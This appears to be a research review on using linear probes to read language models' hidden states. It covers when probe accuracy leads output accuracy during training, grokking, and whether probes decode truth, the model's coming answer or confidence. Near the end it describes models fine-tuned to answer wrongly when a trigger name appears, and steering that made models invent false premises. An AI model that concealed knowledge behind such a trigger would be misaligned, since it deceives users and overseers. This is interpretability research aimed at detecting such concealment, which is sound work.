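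A test for hidden knowledge should therefore compare the probe with a baseline that uses a few logits chosen in advance and has at most a handful of fitted parameters. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) has a reasonable design for free-form answers. Its baseline is a logistic regression with four inputs: whether the first answer was right, that answer's average log probability, the model's stated confidence, and the difference in log probability between the two possible verdicts on the answer. The probe has to predict better than all four inputs combined.

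A linear probe on the hidden state can be less accurate than a score computed from the output probabilities, because the softmax combines the logits in a way that a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries can't reproduce. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) tried to predict when a model could safely stop at a middle layer and emit its next token from there. A confidence score computed through the readout had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, while a logistic classifier on all 896 entries of the same hidden state reached only 0.59 to 0.75.

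## Tracking probe and output accuracy through training

A gap between probe and output accuracy in a finished network doesn't show whether the network would have learned to give the right answers with more training. To see how the gap develops, researchers run the same items through checkpoints saved during training, train a new probe on each checkpoint's hidden states, and plot the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the network's own answers against the training step. The plot shows when a probe could first read the answer and when the network began to give it.

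### Setting the two dates

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. Billa dated each ability to the first checkpoint at which the outputs were at least 50% accurate and stayed so for three checkpoints in a row, so that one lucky checkpoint couldn't set the date. At some checkpoints where a model couldn't yet do a task, a linear probe could already read the correct output token from its last layer. (Each probe had only 200 examples, 40 of them for testing, so a single accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about eight points.)

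The choice of accuracy threshold can determine whether the probe or the outputs reach it first. Suppose a probe's accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 100% over 1,000 steps, while the outputs jump from 50% to 100% at step 800. The probe reaches 60% at step 200, 600 steps before the outputs, but reaches 95% at step 900, 100 steps after them.

The timing also depends on which output the researcher scores. In Billa's models, the log probability of the right answer crossed the midpoint of its range 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50%. Accuracy at that earlier point was usually between 0 and 15%. A probe that becomes accurate before the emitted answers do may therefore not be ahead of the output probabilities.

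### Why the readout can be late

The readout starts from random weights and learns along with everything else. When the correct next token is $y$ and the final hidden state is $h$, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the row for each token $v$ by

$$\Delta w_v = \eta\,(\mathbf{1}[v=y] - p_v)\,h$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the model gave to $v$. The row for the correct token moves towards $h$ and all the others move away from it. The readout has to learn tens of thousands of rows in this way from ordinary text, while a probe for subject number gets hundreds of examples of that one distinction.

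The logit margin between two words can therefore change for more than one reason. If $d$ is the difference between their rows, then between two checkpoints

$$\Delta m = \Delta h \cdot d + h \cdot \Delta d + \Delta h \cdot \Delta d$$

The change in the margin $m = h \cdot d$ between two checkpoints is the sum of three terms. The first comes from the change in the hidden state $h$, the second from the change in the readout $d$, and the third from the product of both changes. In an invented example with a plural subject, a positive margin means the model answers "are". At the earlier checkpoint $h = (2, 1)$ and $d = (-0.5, 0.2)$, so $m = -0.8$ and the model answers "is". At the later one $h = (3, 1)$ and $d = (0.5, 0.2)$, so $m = 1.7$. The three terms are −0.5, 2 and 1. The first is negative because the change in the hidden state would have made the answer worse with the old readout. A probe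 on the first entry of $h$ could have been right at both checkpoints, but judging by the outputs alone, we would conclude that the model gained the ability only by the later one.

### Subject number in Pythia

He and colleagues looked for this delay in Pythia's public checkpoints. Their simplest test has 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", made by combining 20 nouns, each in the singular and plural, with eight phrases that end in a singular noun. An output counts as correct if the right verb, "is" or "are", has the higher logit. At step 512 of 143,000, a linear probe on the final hidden state of Pythia-6.9B was 93% accurate, while the outputs were 50% accurate. By step 2,000, both were 100% accurate.

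Three controls make it unlikely that the probe worked out grammatical number by itself. Its accuracy was only 60% on the untrained network (step 0), and probes trained on the prompt's tokens or on random Gaussian features stayed near chance. The token probe probably failed because prompts that shared a noun were always in the same fold, so memorizing which nouns were plural didn't help it classify new ones. The network must have learned a feature common to plural nouns and carried it past "cabinet" to the last position.

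The delay is hard to measure because there are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. The outputs had already improved by step 1,000, so they began to catch up at some point in those 488 steps, which make up about 0.3% of pretraining.

The gap didn't close on every task. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B, where chance is 50%.

| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, end of training | Outputs, end of training |
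|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" (are/is) | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| "The judge by the street" (appears/appear) | 43% | 100% | 97% |
| "The author that the senators admire" (likes/like) | 73% | 100% | 91% |
| "The author that admires the senators" (likes/like) | 73% | 100% | 75% |
| Which of two people receives an object | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 86% | 100% | 63% |
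| Which of two numbers is smaller | 86% | 100% | 45% |
| Whether "84 is greater than 64" is true | 89% | 99% | 51% |

In the last four rows, the probe on the network's hidden states was at least 86% accurate at step 0, even though a network with random weights can't compare numbers. According to He and colleagues, the probe may learn a value for each number from its token, since the same numbers recur in training and test pairs. They conclude that these rows don't show that the model encodes the comparison. Yuchi and colleagues' number probes have the same problem, since they could do the subtraction themselves.

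The two sets of relative clauses use the same verbs, so the frequency of the answer words can't explain why the outputs were more accurate on one set than on the other. The probes on the trained network were perfect on both.

A misplaced cut-off, as in the model that always answered YES, could explain part of the early gap on subject number. Language models learn overall word frequencies first, so an early checkpoint might give "is" the higher logit on every prompt. The margin's AUROC at each checkpoint would show whether the margin was nonetheless higher for plural subjects than for singular ones.

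### Reading one checkpoint with another's readout

To separate the readout's contribution, He and colleagues kept the hidden state from checkpoint $t$ and applied the readout from checkpoint $s$:

$$m^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)} \cdot \big(w^{(s)}_{\text{right}} - w^{(s)}_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

If a readout from later in training gets more answers right from the same hidden states, those states already contained the information in a form that the later readout can use.

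Applying a later readout to earlier hidden states can improve ordinary next-token prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's step-256 readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The same replacement at step 512 lowered it by 0.15. Nearly all of the larger gain came from the seven languages that use neither the Latin nor the Cyrillic alphabet. English made up most of Pythia's training text but only 2.3% of the tokens in this test. On English, the step-1,000 readout raised the loss at step 256 by 0.73 nats, and the best readout, from step 512, lowered it by only 0.05. So the readout lagged behind the hidden states mainly on text that the model had rarely seen.

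For subject number, swapping in another checkpoint's readout mostly fails. He and colleagues applied the readouts from all the other intermediate checkpoints to Pythia-6.9B's hidden states from step 512, and even the best was at chance. If the readout alone had developed late, a later readout should have worked, so the hidden states must have changed too, unless every readout had the same misplaced cut-off.

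There is one striking gain on this task, in Pythia-1B. On hidden states from step 1,000, the model's own readout was right 80.0% of the time and the final readout 92.5%. The cabinet prompt in the first section is one of these items. But two checkpoints may represent similar things in rotated coordinate systems, so He and colleagues also rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 one as closely as possible. A rotation preserves every length and angle among the rows, yet accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain therefore depends on the exact directions of the final rows, and not on a better arrangement of the words relative to one another. The rotation is a compromise over the whole vocabulary and may misplace the two rows that matter here, so this doesn't prove that the original gain was an accident. It does make it weak evidence that the step-1,000 readout was the bottleneck. (The next-token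 gains were more robust. The same kind of alignment left the best readout for the early hidden states unchanged.)

This margin depends on only a few directions. He et al. approximated the final readout as a sum of learned components, each shared by a group of words, and applied this approximation to the step-1,000 hidden states. Removing eight of the 24,576 components lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 48.7%, and keeping only those eight gave 93.8%. Removing eight randomly chosen similar components had almost no effect.

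### When the readout develops

The same components show when the readout changes. He and colleagues fitted one set of components to every token's row at 32 checkpoints to follow how a component grew, faded or rotated. In three Pythia models, several kinds of change coincided between steps 512 and 1,600. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training recipe, the changes also peaked early, but the peak was no sharper than might occur by chance ($p = 0.12$).

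The readout rows begin to reflect word meaning at about the same time. He and colleagues trained classifiers on the readout rows of Pythia-160M to detect 35 categories of word, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000. The researchers called a category decodable only when its accuracy was at least five points above its own starting value for three checkpoints in a row, to avoid counting what random rows already provide. This would be a sensible rule for using a probe to date when any ability appears.

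These observations don't show that the readout's pace causes the gap, so He and colleagues tested this by training models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights on the same 10 billion tokens, changing only the readout's learning rate. The gap between probe and outputs closed by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate, and by step 1,024 at both the normal rate and four times that rate. At steps 256 and 512, the gap was smallest in the run with the fastest readout. Pairing hidden states with readouts from other checkpoints ranked the runs in the same order. In the slowest run, hidden states from step 256 did best with the readout from step 512, by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after alignment. In the fastest run, each checkpoint's own readout worked best with its hidden states. The runs' final losses were all within 0.06 nats of each other.

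This is the best evidence that a slow readout can delay the outputs, but it is narrow. Each learning rate was tested in only one run. The readout held 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its speed may matter less in larger models. The probe predicted only which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, which is very different from predicting grammar or arithmetic. From step 2,048 the outputs were more accurate than the probe in every run, so the probe missed some of the information in the hidden states. Changing the readout's learning rate also changes the hidden states, because the layers below learn from gradients that pass through the readout.

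All of the Pythia tasks compare just two words, and a model can rank the right word above the wrong one without producing it as the answer. On "The author that admires the senators", the final Pythia-6.9B gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one 75% of the time, but that verb was never its most likely next token.

### Delayed generalisation

The best-known case of hidden progress during training is "grokking". Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks could fit their training examples perfectly while failing on new ones, then much later suddenly get the new ones right.

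Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what happens in one such network. It adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 113, so that 112 + 3 gives 2, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It reached 100% accuracy on those pairs early, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to generalise to the rest. The finished network represents each number as sines and cosines at a few frequencies, combines them with trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit of roughly

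$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\big), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

All five cosines equal 1 when $c$ is the right answer. For any other $c$ they are out of step and partly cancel.

Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could follow the mechanism at earlier checkpoints. They measured the loss after removing every frequency except these five, and again after removing only these five. Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. They divide training into memorisation, formation of the general mechanism, and a "cleanup" in which weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removes the memorised solution. Test accuracy jumps during the cleanup, after the general mechanism has formed. This is close to a case of a network having knowledge that its outputs don't yet show, and the evidence is a known mechanism, not just a probe. But computing the two measures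 requires knowing the finished algorithm, so nobody could have used them to predict an ability that no network had yet learned.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, use measures that don't depend on the algorithm. Their tasks were modular addition, combining two permutations of five objects, and finding the parity of three hidden positions in a string of 40 signs. At each checkpoint, they projected the hidden states onto random subspaces and found the smallest number of dimensions at which the answers were linearly separable at least half of the time. A lower number means that the answers are easier to separate.

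Chou and colleagues found that this number fell gradually throughout training, whereas an earlier explanation of grokking was that the hidden states hardly change until test accuracy jumps. Before test accuracy began to rise, the number had already made 20% to 80% of its total drop on training items and 5% to 50% on test items. At the low end, nearly all of the improvement on test items came during or after the jump.

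They also argue that the readout is biased towards the training items during this period. Their evidence is that the similarities among hidden states matched the similarities among labels much better for training items than for test items. This difference was largest between the point where training accuracy reached 100% and the jump, then shrank to nearly nothing. It was much smaller in comparable networks that didn't grok. However, the measure is only indirect evidence about the network's actual readout weights, because it uses the dot products between hidden states instead of the weights themselves. These dot products determine how learning one item changes the readout's output for another, so the measure shows which items a readout would learn first from those hidden states.

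Comparing probe and output accuracy directly gave a different result on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues had earlier produced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of digit images, by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Test accuracy rose late and reached only about 80%, although much simpler classifiers reach 98%. Chou and colleagues trained probes on the same 1,000 images, so the probes had no labels that the network lacked. Before the jump, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe. But over the same period, the probe's accuracy declined and the classes became harder to separate. With normal initial weights and all the data, the late jump and these other effects disappeared.

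The MNIST network's hidden states were getting worse, though the gap between probe and output accuracy alone might have suggested that the network was learning to recognise digits. A probe's lead is therefore evidence of hidden progress only if the probe's accuracy is rising. The gap could also mislead in a network trained on some deliberately wrong labels. The probe predicted the correct labels better than the network did, partly because the network had learned to reproduce the wrong ones.

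### Reasoning tasks

Probe accuracy isn't always clearly ahead of output accuracy. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on invented facts, such as the heights of 1,000 people, and on questions that combine them, such as which of three people is tallest. Some models gave only the answer, and others first wrote out the intermediate steps. The test questions were about people whose individual facts had appeared in training but who had never been part of a combined question there.

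Pengmei and colleagues trained probes for the final answer at every layer throughout training. In models that gave only the answer, the probes failed at the early layers, improved through the middle ones and did best near the output. In models that had written out their steps, probe accuracy was high at every layer, presumably because the text already contained the heights. They report where in the network the answer becomes decodable, but they don't report any period when the probes were more accurate than the outputs.

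A delay did appear between two kinds of output, the written steps and the final answer. Partway through training, models often gave the right answer after writing wrong or contradictory steps, and the steps and the answer agreed only later. The parts of an ability don't always appear in the order a person would use them to solve the problem.

### Overtrained mice

In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Berners-Lee and colleagues' recordings from the piriform cortex, which processes smell, in four mice. The mice learned to distinguish one target mixture of three odours from hundreds of other mixtures. They were nearly perfect after eight days, and their performance stayed flat over another 18 days of training. During those 18 days, a linear classifier trained on the neurons' firing rates became steadily more accurate at telling target from non-target, and the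 firing patterns for the two classes moved further apart. Mice that had trained for longer tended to do better on new mixtures that shared one odour with the target.

The mice already gave the right answer almost every time, so their behaviour had little room to improve, and the classifier did not reveal an answer that behaviour failed to show. The classifier also had only about 15 neurons and 200 trials a day, while the mouse could use its whole brain. The classifier's improvement may mean that the signal became easier to read from a small sample of neurons, not that the mouse gained information. The study does suggest that a flat score can hide changes that matter for a harder test. Kumar and colleagues use the same idea to explain an old finding in psychology, that animals trained past mastery sometimes learn the reversed task faster. In their simulated network, retraining only the readout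 reversed the answers when the hidden features came from the original task, but not when the features were random. Psychologists dispute how general the effect is in animals.

### Whether a lead predicts the ability

There is reason to expect the outputs to catch up with a probe on the final hidden state. If the hidden states stayed fixed, the next-token loss would be a convex function of the readout, with no poor local minima, so training would move the readout towards the one that best predicts the training text as a whole from those states. But if a distinction rarely helps to predict that text, training would do little to bring it into the outputs, however well a probe decodes it.

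The results of He and colleagues include a small test of such forecasts. The test uses all the cases in which the untrained probe was within ten points of chance, so that any lead reflects something learned.

| Model and task | Probe, step 512 | Outputs, step 512 | Outputs, step 2,000 | Outputs, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, the same | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
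| Pythia-1B, "The judge by the street" | 98% | 48% | 93% | 97% |
| Pythia-6.9B, the same | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |
| Pythia-6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

Of the five abilities with accurate probes at step 512, four soon appeared in the network's outputs. The exception had the most accurate probe of all, but its outputs were still wrong a fifth of the time after another 142,000 steps. The sixth ability appeared without a clear earlier sign in the probe's results. These cases are too few and too similar to estimate how often an accurate probe predicts that an ability will soon appear. But in these cases, the probe's accuracy didn't distinguish the gaps between probe and output accuracy that closed quickly from the one that never fully closed.

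If the probe combines the parts itself, its accuracy may not predict any later improvement in the network's outputs. The number probes were over 85% accurate before training began, but after 143,000 steps Pythia-6.9B's outputs were near chance on two of the three number tasks. On one of those two, output accuracy reached about 75% early in training and then fell to 45%, so an ability that appears in the outputs may not last.

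The outputs of Pengmei and colleagues' models show that a model can get the parts of a task right and still fail to combine them. One task was to find the only person who met two conditions. On people held out from the combined questions, models that wrote out their steps got 93% of the intermediate steps right, listing the people who met each condition. But they named the person on both lists only 1% of the time, even after 200,000 training steps. A probe for either list would presumably have been accurate throughout.

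Other studies report much higher success rates, but for measures of geometry instead of probes. Billa tracked the effective number of dimensions that the hidden states occupy, which collapses and then recovers early in training. On hard tasks, the low point came before the model gained the ability in 100% of cases. But the collapse occurred within the first 1,000 steps on every task, and the hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn, so almost any early event would have come first. The models also learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size, and training ended early for one of the other two, so a forecast that the model would always learn the task would have been wrong at most twice. In a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, the low point came about 49,000 steps before the model gained the ability on a test of logical deduction, but that test has only 26 items.

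Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measured the distance between the average hidden states of different answers, divided by the spread within each answer, and predicted that grokking would follow once this ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In all eight runs on modular multiplication, the ratio reached that threshold 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95%. With more training data, it did so at the same time as the jump in test accuracy or 500 steps later. This is partly because the rule can't give a signal until after step 3,000, and those networks had generalised by about then.

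The signal did not reliably predict when a network would generalise. In five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the signal ranged from 7% to 99%. Golwala also changed the training when the signal appeared. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth stopped two of three networks from generalising within 20,000 steps, whereas unchanged runs took about 5,600 on average. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed generalisation to about step 16,300. The changed and unchanged runs had the same hidden states when the signal appeared, so whether its prediction was correct depended on the training that followed.

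These studies don't measure how often a probe's higher accuracy wrongly predicts that the network will learn a task, because the networks eventually learned almost everything tested. A proper test would use probes at an early checkpoint to forecast which of many tasks the network will learn, include some that it never learns, and count how many forecasts were correct. It would also need to compare these with forecasts based on the outputs alone, such as a rising margin or log probability, since those measures often improve before the answers do and need no labels beyond the ones used to score the answers.

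## Working out what the probe is decoding

A probe learns whatever in the hidden states best predicts its labels. When researchers train one on correctness, it could be accurate by decoding any of at least four things: the right answer, the answer the model is about to give, how likely the model is to be right, or what the person who labelled the data would say. These agree on most items, so high accuracy doesn't show which one the probe decodes.

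### Items on which the four differ

The table gives the output of four ideal probes on five yes-or-no questions, with invented answers for the model and the labeller.

| Question | Right answer | Model's coming answer | Model's chance of being right | Labeller's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Tokyo in Japan? | yes | yes | high | yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | no | no | high | no |
| Is Vaduz the capital of Liechtenstein? | yes | no | low | yes |
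| Does the colour red enrage bulls? | no | no | high | yes |
| Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? | no | yes | high | yes |

The model guesses about Vaduz, while the labeller looks it up. Both repeat the myth about the Great Wall, but only the labeller repeats the one about bulls. The model's chance of being right about the Great Wall is "high" because the hidden state can reflect only the model's misplaced confidence.

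To check whether a probe decodes the model's coming answer, researchers can score it on questions the model gets wrong. If these are yes-or-no questions, a probe that decodes the coming answer will get them all wrong. A probe that decodes the model's chance of success has only one score per question, so it can't rank a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues' measure $K$ requires this ranking. To check whether a probe decodes the labeller's view, researchers need questions the labeller got wrong and a better source for the answers. There is no separate test for whether a probe decodes the right answer, but that is the remaining explanation if it passes the other three tests.

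Some datasets make these tests impossible. On yes-or-no questions, if you know any two of the right answer, the model's answer and whether the model was correct, you can work out the third. Villuri and colleagues' smallest model answered YES every time, so it was correct exactly when the right answer was YES. A probe trained to predict whether the model was correct would have had the same labels as one trained to predict the right answer.

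### The answer the model is about to give

Cox and colleagues built a probe to predict the model's answer before it wrote out its reasoning. The probe was the difference between the model's mean activations, just before the written reasoning, on questions it went on to answer "yes" and on those it went on to answer "no". They also shuffled the options so that predicting the letter A or B would not help.

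Their results show that the probe predicts the model's answers even when those answers are wrong. When Gemma 2 2B judged whether statements contained anachronisms, 77.2% of its final answers were correct, and the probe predicted its answers, right or wrong, with an AUROC of 0.997. A probe that tracked the correct answers instead would have disagreed with the model on 23% of items, giving an AUROC of about 0.77 if the errors were evenly spread.

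A probe like this could easily pass for evidence of hidden knowledge. On the same task, Qwen2.5-7B was right 75.2% of the time when it had to answer at once and 87.0% of the time after writing out its reasoning. The probe predicted the later answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Compared with the immediate answers, it would therefore seem to be ahead by up to 12 points, although it reads only what the model will shortly say. (The two prompts differ, which may explain part of the difference.)

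Steering the model, by adding the probe's direction to its hidden states as it wrote, often reversed its answer. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an abstract of the same work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reports that this happened in over 50% of cases, well above the rate for unrelated directions. Some steered models invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

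Cox and colleagues are cautious about what the direction represents. They kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may come from directly making the answer word more likely. When they used the model's readout to convert the directions into words, they mostly found general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. The probe may therefore be decoding a judgement of plausibility, which usually leads to the answer.

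The model's answer is also less settled than a high AUROC suggests. Replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on the anachronism task, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers for every model.

### When intermediate results become decodable

Whether a probe can decode an answer before the reasoning starts seems to depend on how many steps the answer takes. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and trained linear probes to recover each variable's value, a single digit, at every layer and token. Before Qwen2.5-7B started to write, the probes were 99% to 100% accurate on values that needed one calculation, 46% to 55% accurate on values that needed two, and 25% accurate on a value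 that needed three. Once the model was writing out its steps, the probes recovered every value needed for the answer.

A linear probe could in principle add the digits itself, just as Yuchi and colleagues' number probes could subtract. But the problems mixed plus and minus signs at random, so the probe would have to multiply a digit by the sign in front of it, and a weighted sum can't multiply one input by another. A probe that could do the arithmetic should also have decoded the two-step values, which are sums and differences of three digits. The model had therefore probably computed the one-step values itself.

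In problems with an irrelevant equation, even the variable that the model didn't need was 99.1% decodable before the written reasoning and 34.5% decodable during it. The models got nearly every problem right, so the right answer was almost always the same as the answer they went on to give, and these results don't show which of the two the probes decode.

*Reasoning Theater* reports the same dependence on difficulty in much larger models. On recall questions, probes could often predict the final choice from the beginning of the reasoning, but on graduate-level science questions their accuracy started low and rose gradually. When the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, its answers followed the same pattern, so the early answer could be obtained without a probe.

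Probes that pooled information from many tokens averaged 88% accuracy on the recall questions, while linear probes on a single token reached at most 32%, with chance at 25%. Cox and colleagues' linear probes probably did much better because each of their tasks has one property, such as plausibility, that determines every answer, whereas questions on unrelated subjects share only the option letters.

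### How likely the model is to be right

Orgad and colleagues trained their probes to detect a model's errors, so the labels record whether the model's answer was right. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe at the answer's last token had a higher AUROC than the best output-based score, by 0.10 on trivia and 0.21 on mathematics. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the lead was smaller, at 0.04 on trivia and 0.06 on mathematics.

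These probes generalized poorly across datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained them on one of ten datasets and tested them on another, most beat chance, but they rarely beat a baseline that needs no training, which scores an answer by the lowest logit among its tokens. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a kind of skill, and that earlier reports of a universal signal may have been overstated.

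They also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Difficulty is the same for all 30, so a probe that detected only difficulty would choose at random. Choosing with the probe improved accuracy on trivia, mathematics and a test of gender bias. The gain was minimal on trivia questions that the model mostly answered correctly, and reached 30 to 40 points in some groups where it mostly answered wrongly or gave many different answers. The large gains partly reflect how the groups were chosen, since greedy decoding and majority voting almost always fail on questions that a model mostly gets wrong. Still, the probe must have detected something about the individual answers.

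### Probes that see only the question

A probe on the last token of the question can't distinguish sampled answers, so it is a clearer example of a probe reading the model's chance of success. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on trivia questions, using the difference-of-means method, and tested them on other subjects. Their baseline was a classifier that used an embedding of the question's text from a separate model. These are the AUROC ranges across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

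| Test questions | Hidden-state probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models, so much of the signal is in the question itself. The probe generalized to new subjects much better than the classifier, which suggests that it also depends on information about the model. Some models occasionally replied that they didn't know, and the probe gave those questions its lowest scores, which is consistent with a direction that represents confidence.

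The probe's failure on GSM8K doesn't extend to all mathematics, since it did well on sums such as 5 plus 2. Probes trained on GSM8K itself also reached a reasonable AUROC, so the hidden states do contain some signal about success on these problems, but along a different direction. Kudo and colleagues' results suggest a reason. At the end of a multi-step question, the model usually hasn't worked out the answer yet, so whatever predicts success there is unlikely to be the signal of recall that a probe learns from trivia.

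David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, moved the probe slightly later and found a strong signal on mathematics. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. Half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. With those success rates, a classifier that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of

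$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.851}{0.851+0.321} + \frac{0.679}{0.679+0.149}\right) = 0.77$$

Most of the gap between 0.5 and 0.84 could therefore come from difficulty. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones, so difficulty as measured by these two groups isn't the entire explanation. Response length may be another part. David stopped every response at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit, so many of the failures may be unfinished solutions.

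### Why detecting an error is not knowing the answer

Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and a probe detects every one of its errors. If the questions have two options, switching the answer whenever the probe objects gives 100% accuracy. With $c$ options and a random switch, the accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{c-1}$$

where $k$ is the model's original accuracy. That is 73% for four options and barely above 60% for a hundred. On an open-ended question, a perfect error detector only rules out one answer. Finding the right one requires a supply of other candidates that includes it, and a probe that scores it above the rest.

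An error detector may not show what went wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied long solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models. They restarted the model from many points in each failed solution to see whether it could still succeed. Some problems were beyond the model from the start. In other failures, the model almost never recovered after one particular step. In the remaining cases, it could have succeeded from any point they tried.

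Their probe, a small transformer that reads hidden states from successive steps, predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81. Predictions based on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, scored 0.77 to 0.78. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions ruined by one step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the solutions that another attempt could have rescued. None of the single probes they tested located the ruinous step better than a rule based only on the solution's length.

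### Errors that look like recall

A model's internal states can also look the same when it is wrong as when it is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often occur together in the training text, and the same association would give the right answer to a question about where he taught law.

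To find such errors, they had two models complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated. They then trained separate classifiers to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error, with these AUROCs.

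| What the classifier uses | Llama, associated errors | Llama, other errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether what it recalls is true. The overall score of a probe trained on all errors together can obscure this weakness, because associated errors are only 16% of Llama's total. A probe that matched the table's AUROC for each kind of error would score about 0.89 overall. Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of Llama's answers in the most popular group and 1% in the least popular.

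Sorting the errors by how much they depend on the subject's name affects both results. Errors that hardly depend on the name differ from correct answers by construction, and the hidden state at the last token probably reflects that dependence, which makes the 0.93 less impressive. The sorting may also inflate the 0.69. Every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. If about half of the correct answers fall below that average, a score that measured only this dependence could reach an AUROC of around 0.75 without detecting truth.

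However, the probe read the final layer, before the model had produced its answer, and Orgad and colleagues found that probes usually work better on the answer's own tokens. Gemma's answer "BMW" to the question about the Volvo B58 looks like an associated error. Gekhman and colleagues' probe, which scored each candidate name separately, ranked both correct names above "BMW". One example doesn't show how often that happens, but reporting the probe's accuracy separately on associated errors would.

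### Learning the labeller's mistakes

Some labels may also be wrong. Suppose labellers are right on 90% of questions and their mistakes follow a pattern, such as repeating popular myths. A probe that decodes the right answer agrees with 90% of the labels, while one that decodes what labellers would say agrees with all of them. Training therefore favours the second probe if the hidden states make the labellers' view decodable, which is plausible because representing what people would say helps a model predict human writing. Testing on more questions from the same labellers would not reveal the problem, because the wrong probe would still score higher. Random mistakes do less damage because the hidden states don't predict them.

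Working out what the probe is decoding hardly matters for capitals and birth years, since anyone can check the labels. It matters most when the goal is to learn what a model represents about questions that people can't reliably answer, which is how many researchers hope to use probes.

### Models trained to err on cue

One way to study what a probe decodes is to build models that are known to contain the truth but whose outputs contradict it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models, now quite old, on 12 yes-or-no tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For example, they learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

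They trained probes on Alice prompts, where the right answer and the model's answer agree, and tested them on Bob prompts, where the two often differ. They measured success as the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that the probe recovered:

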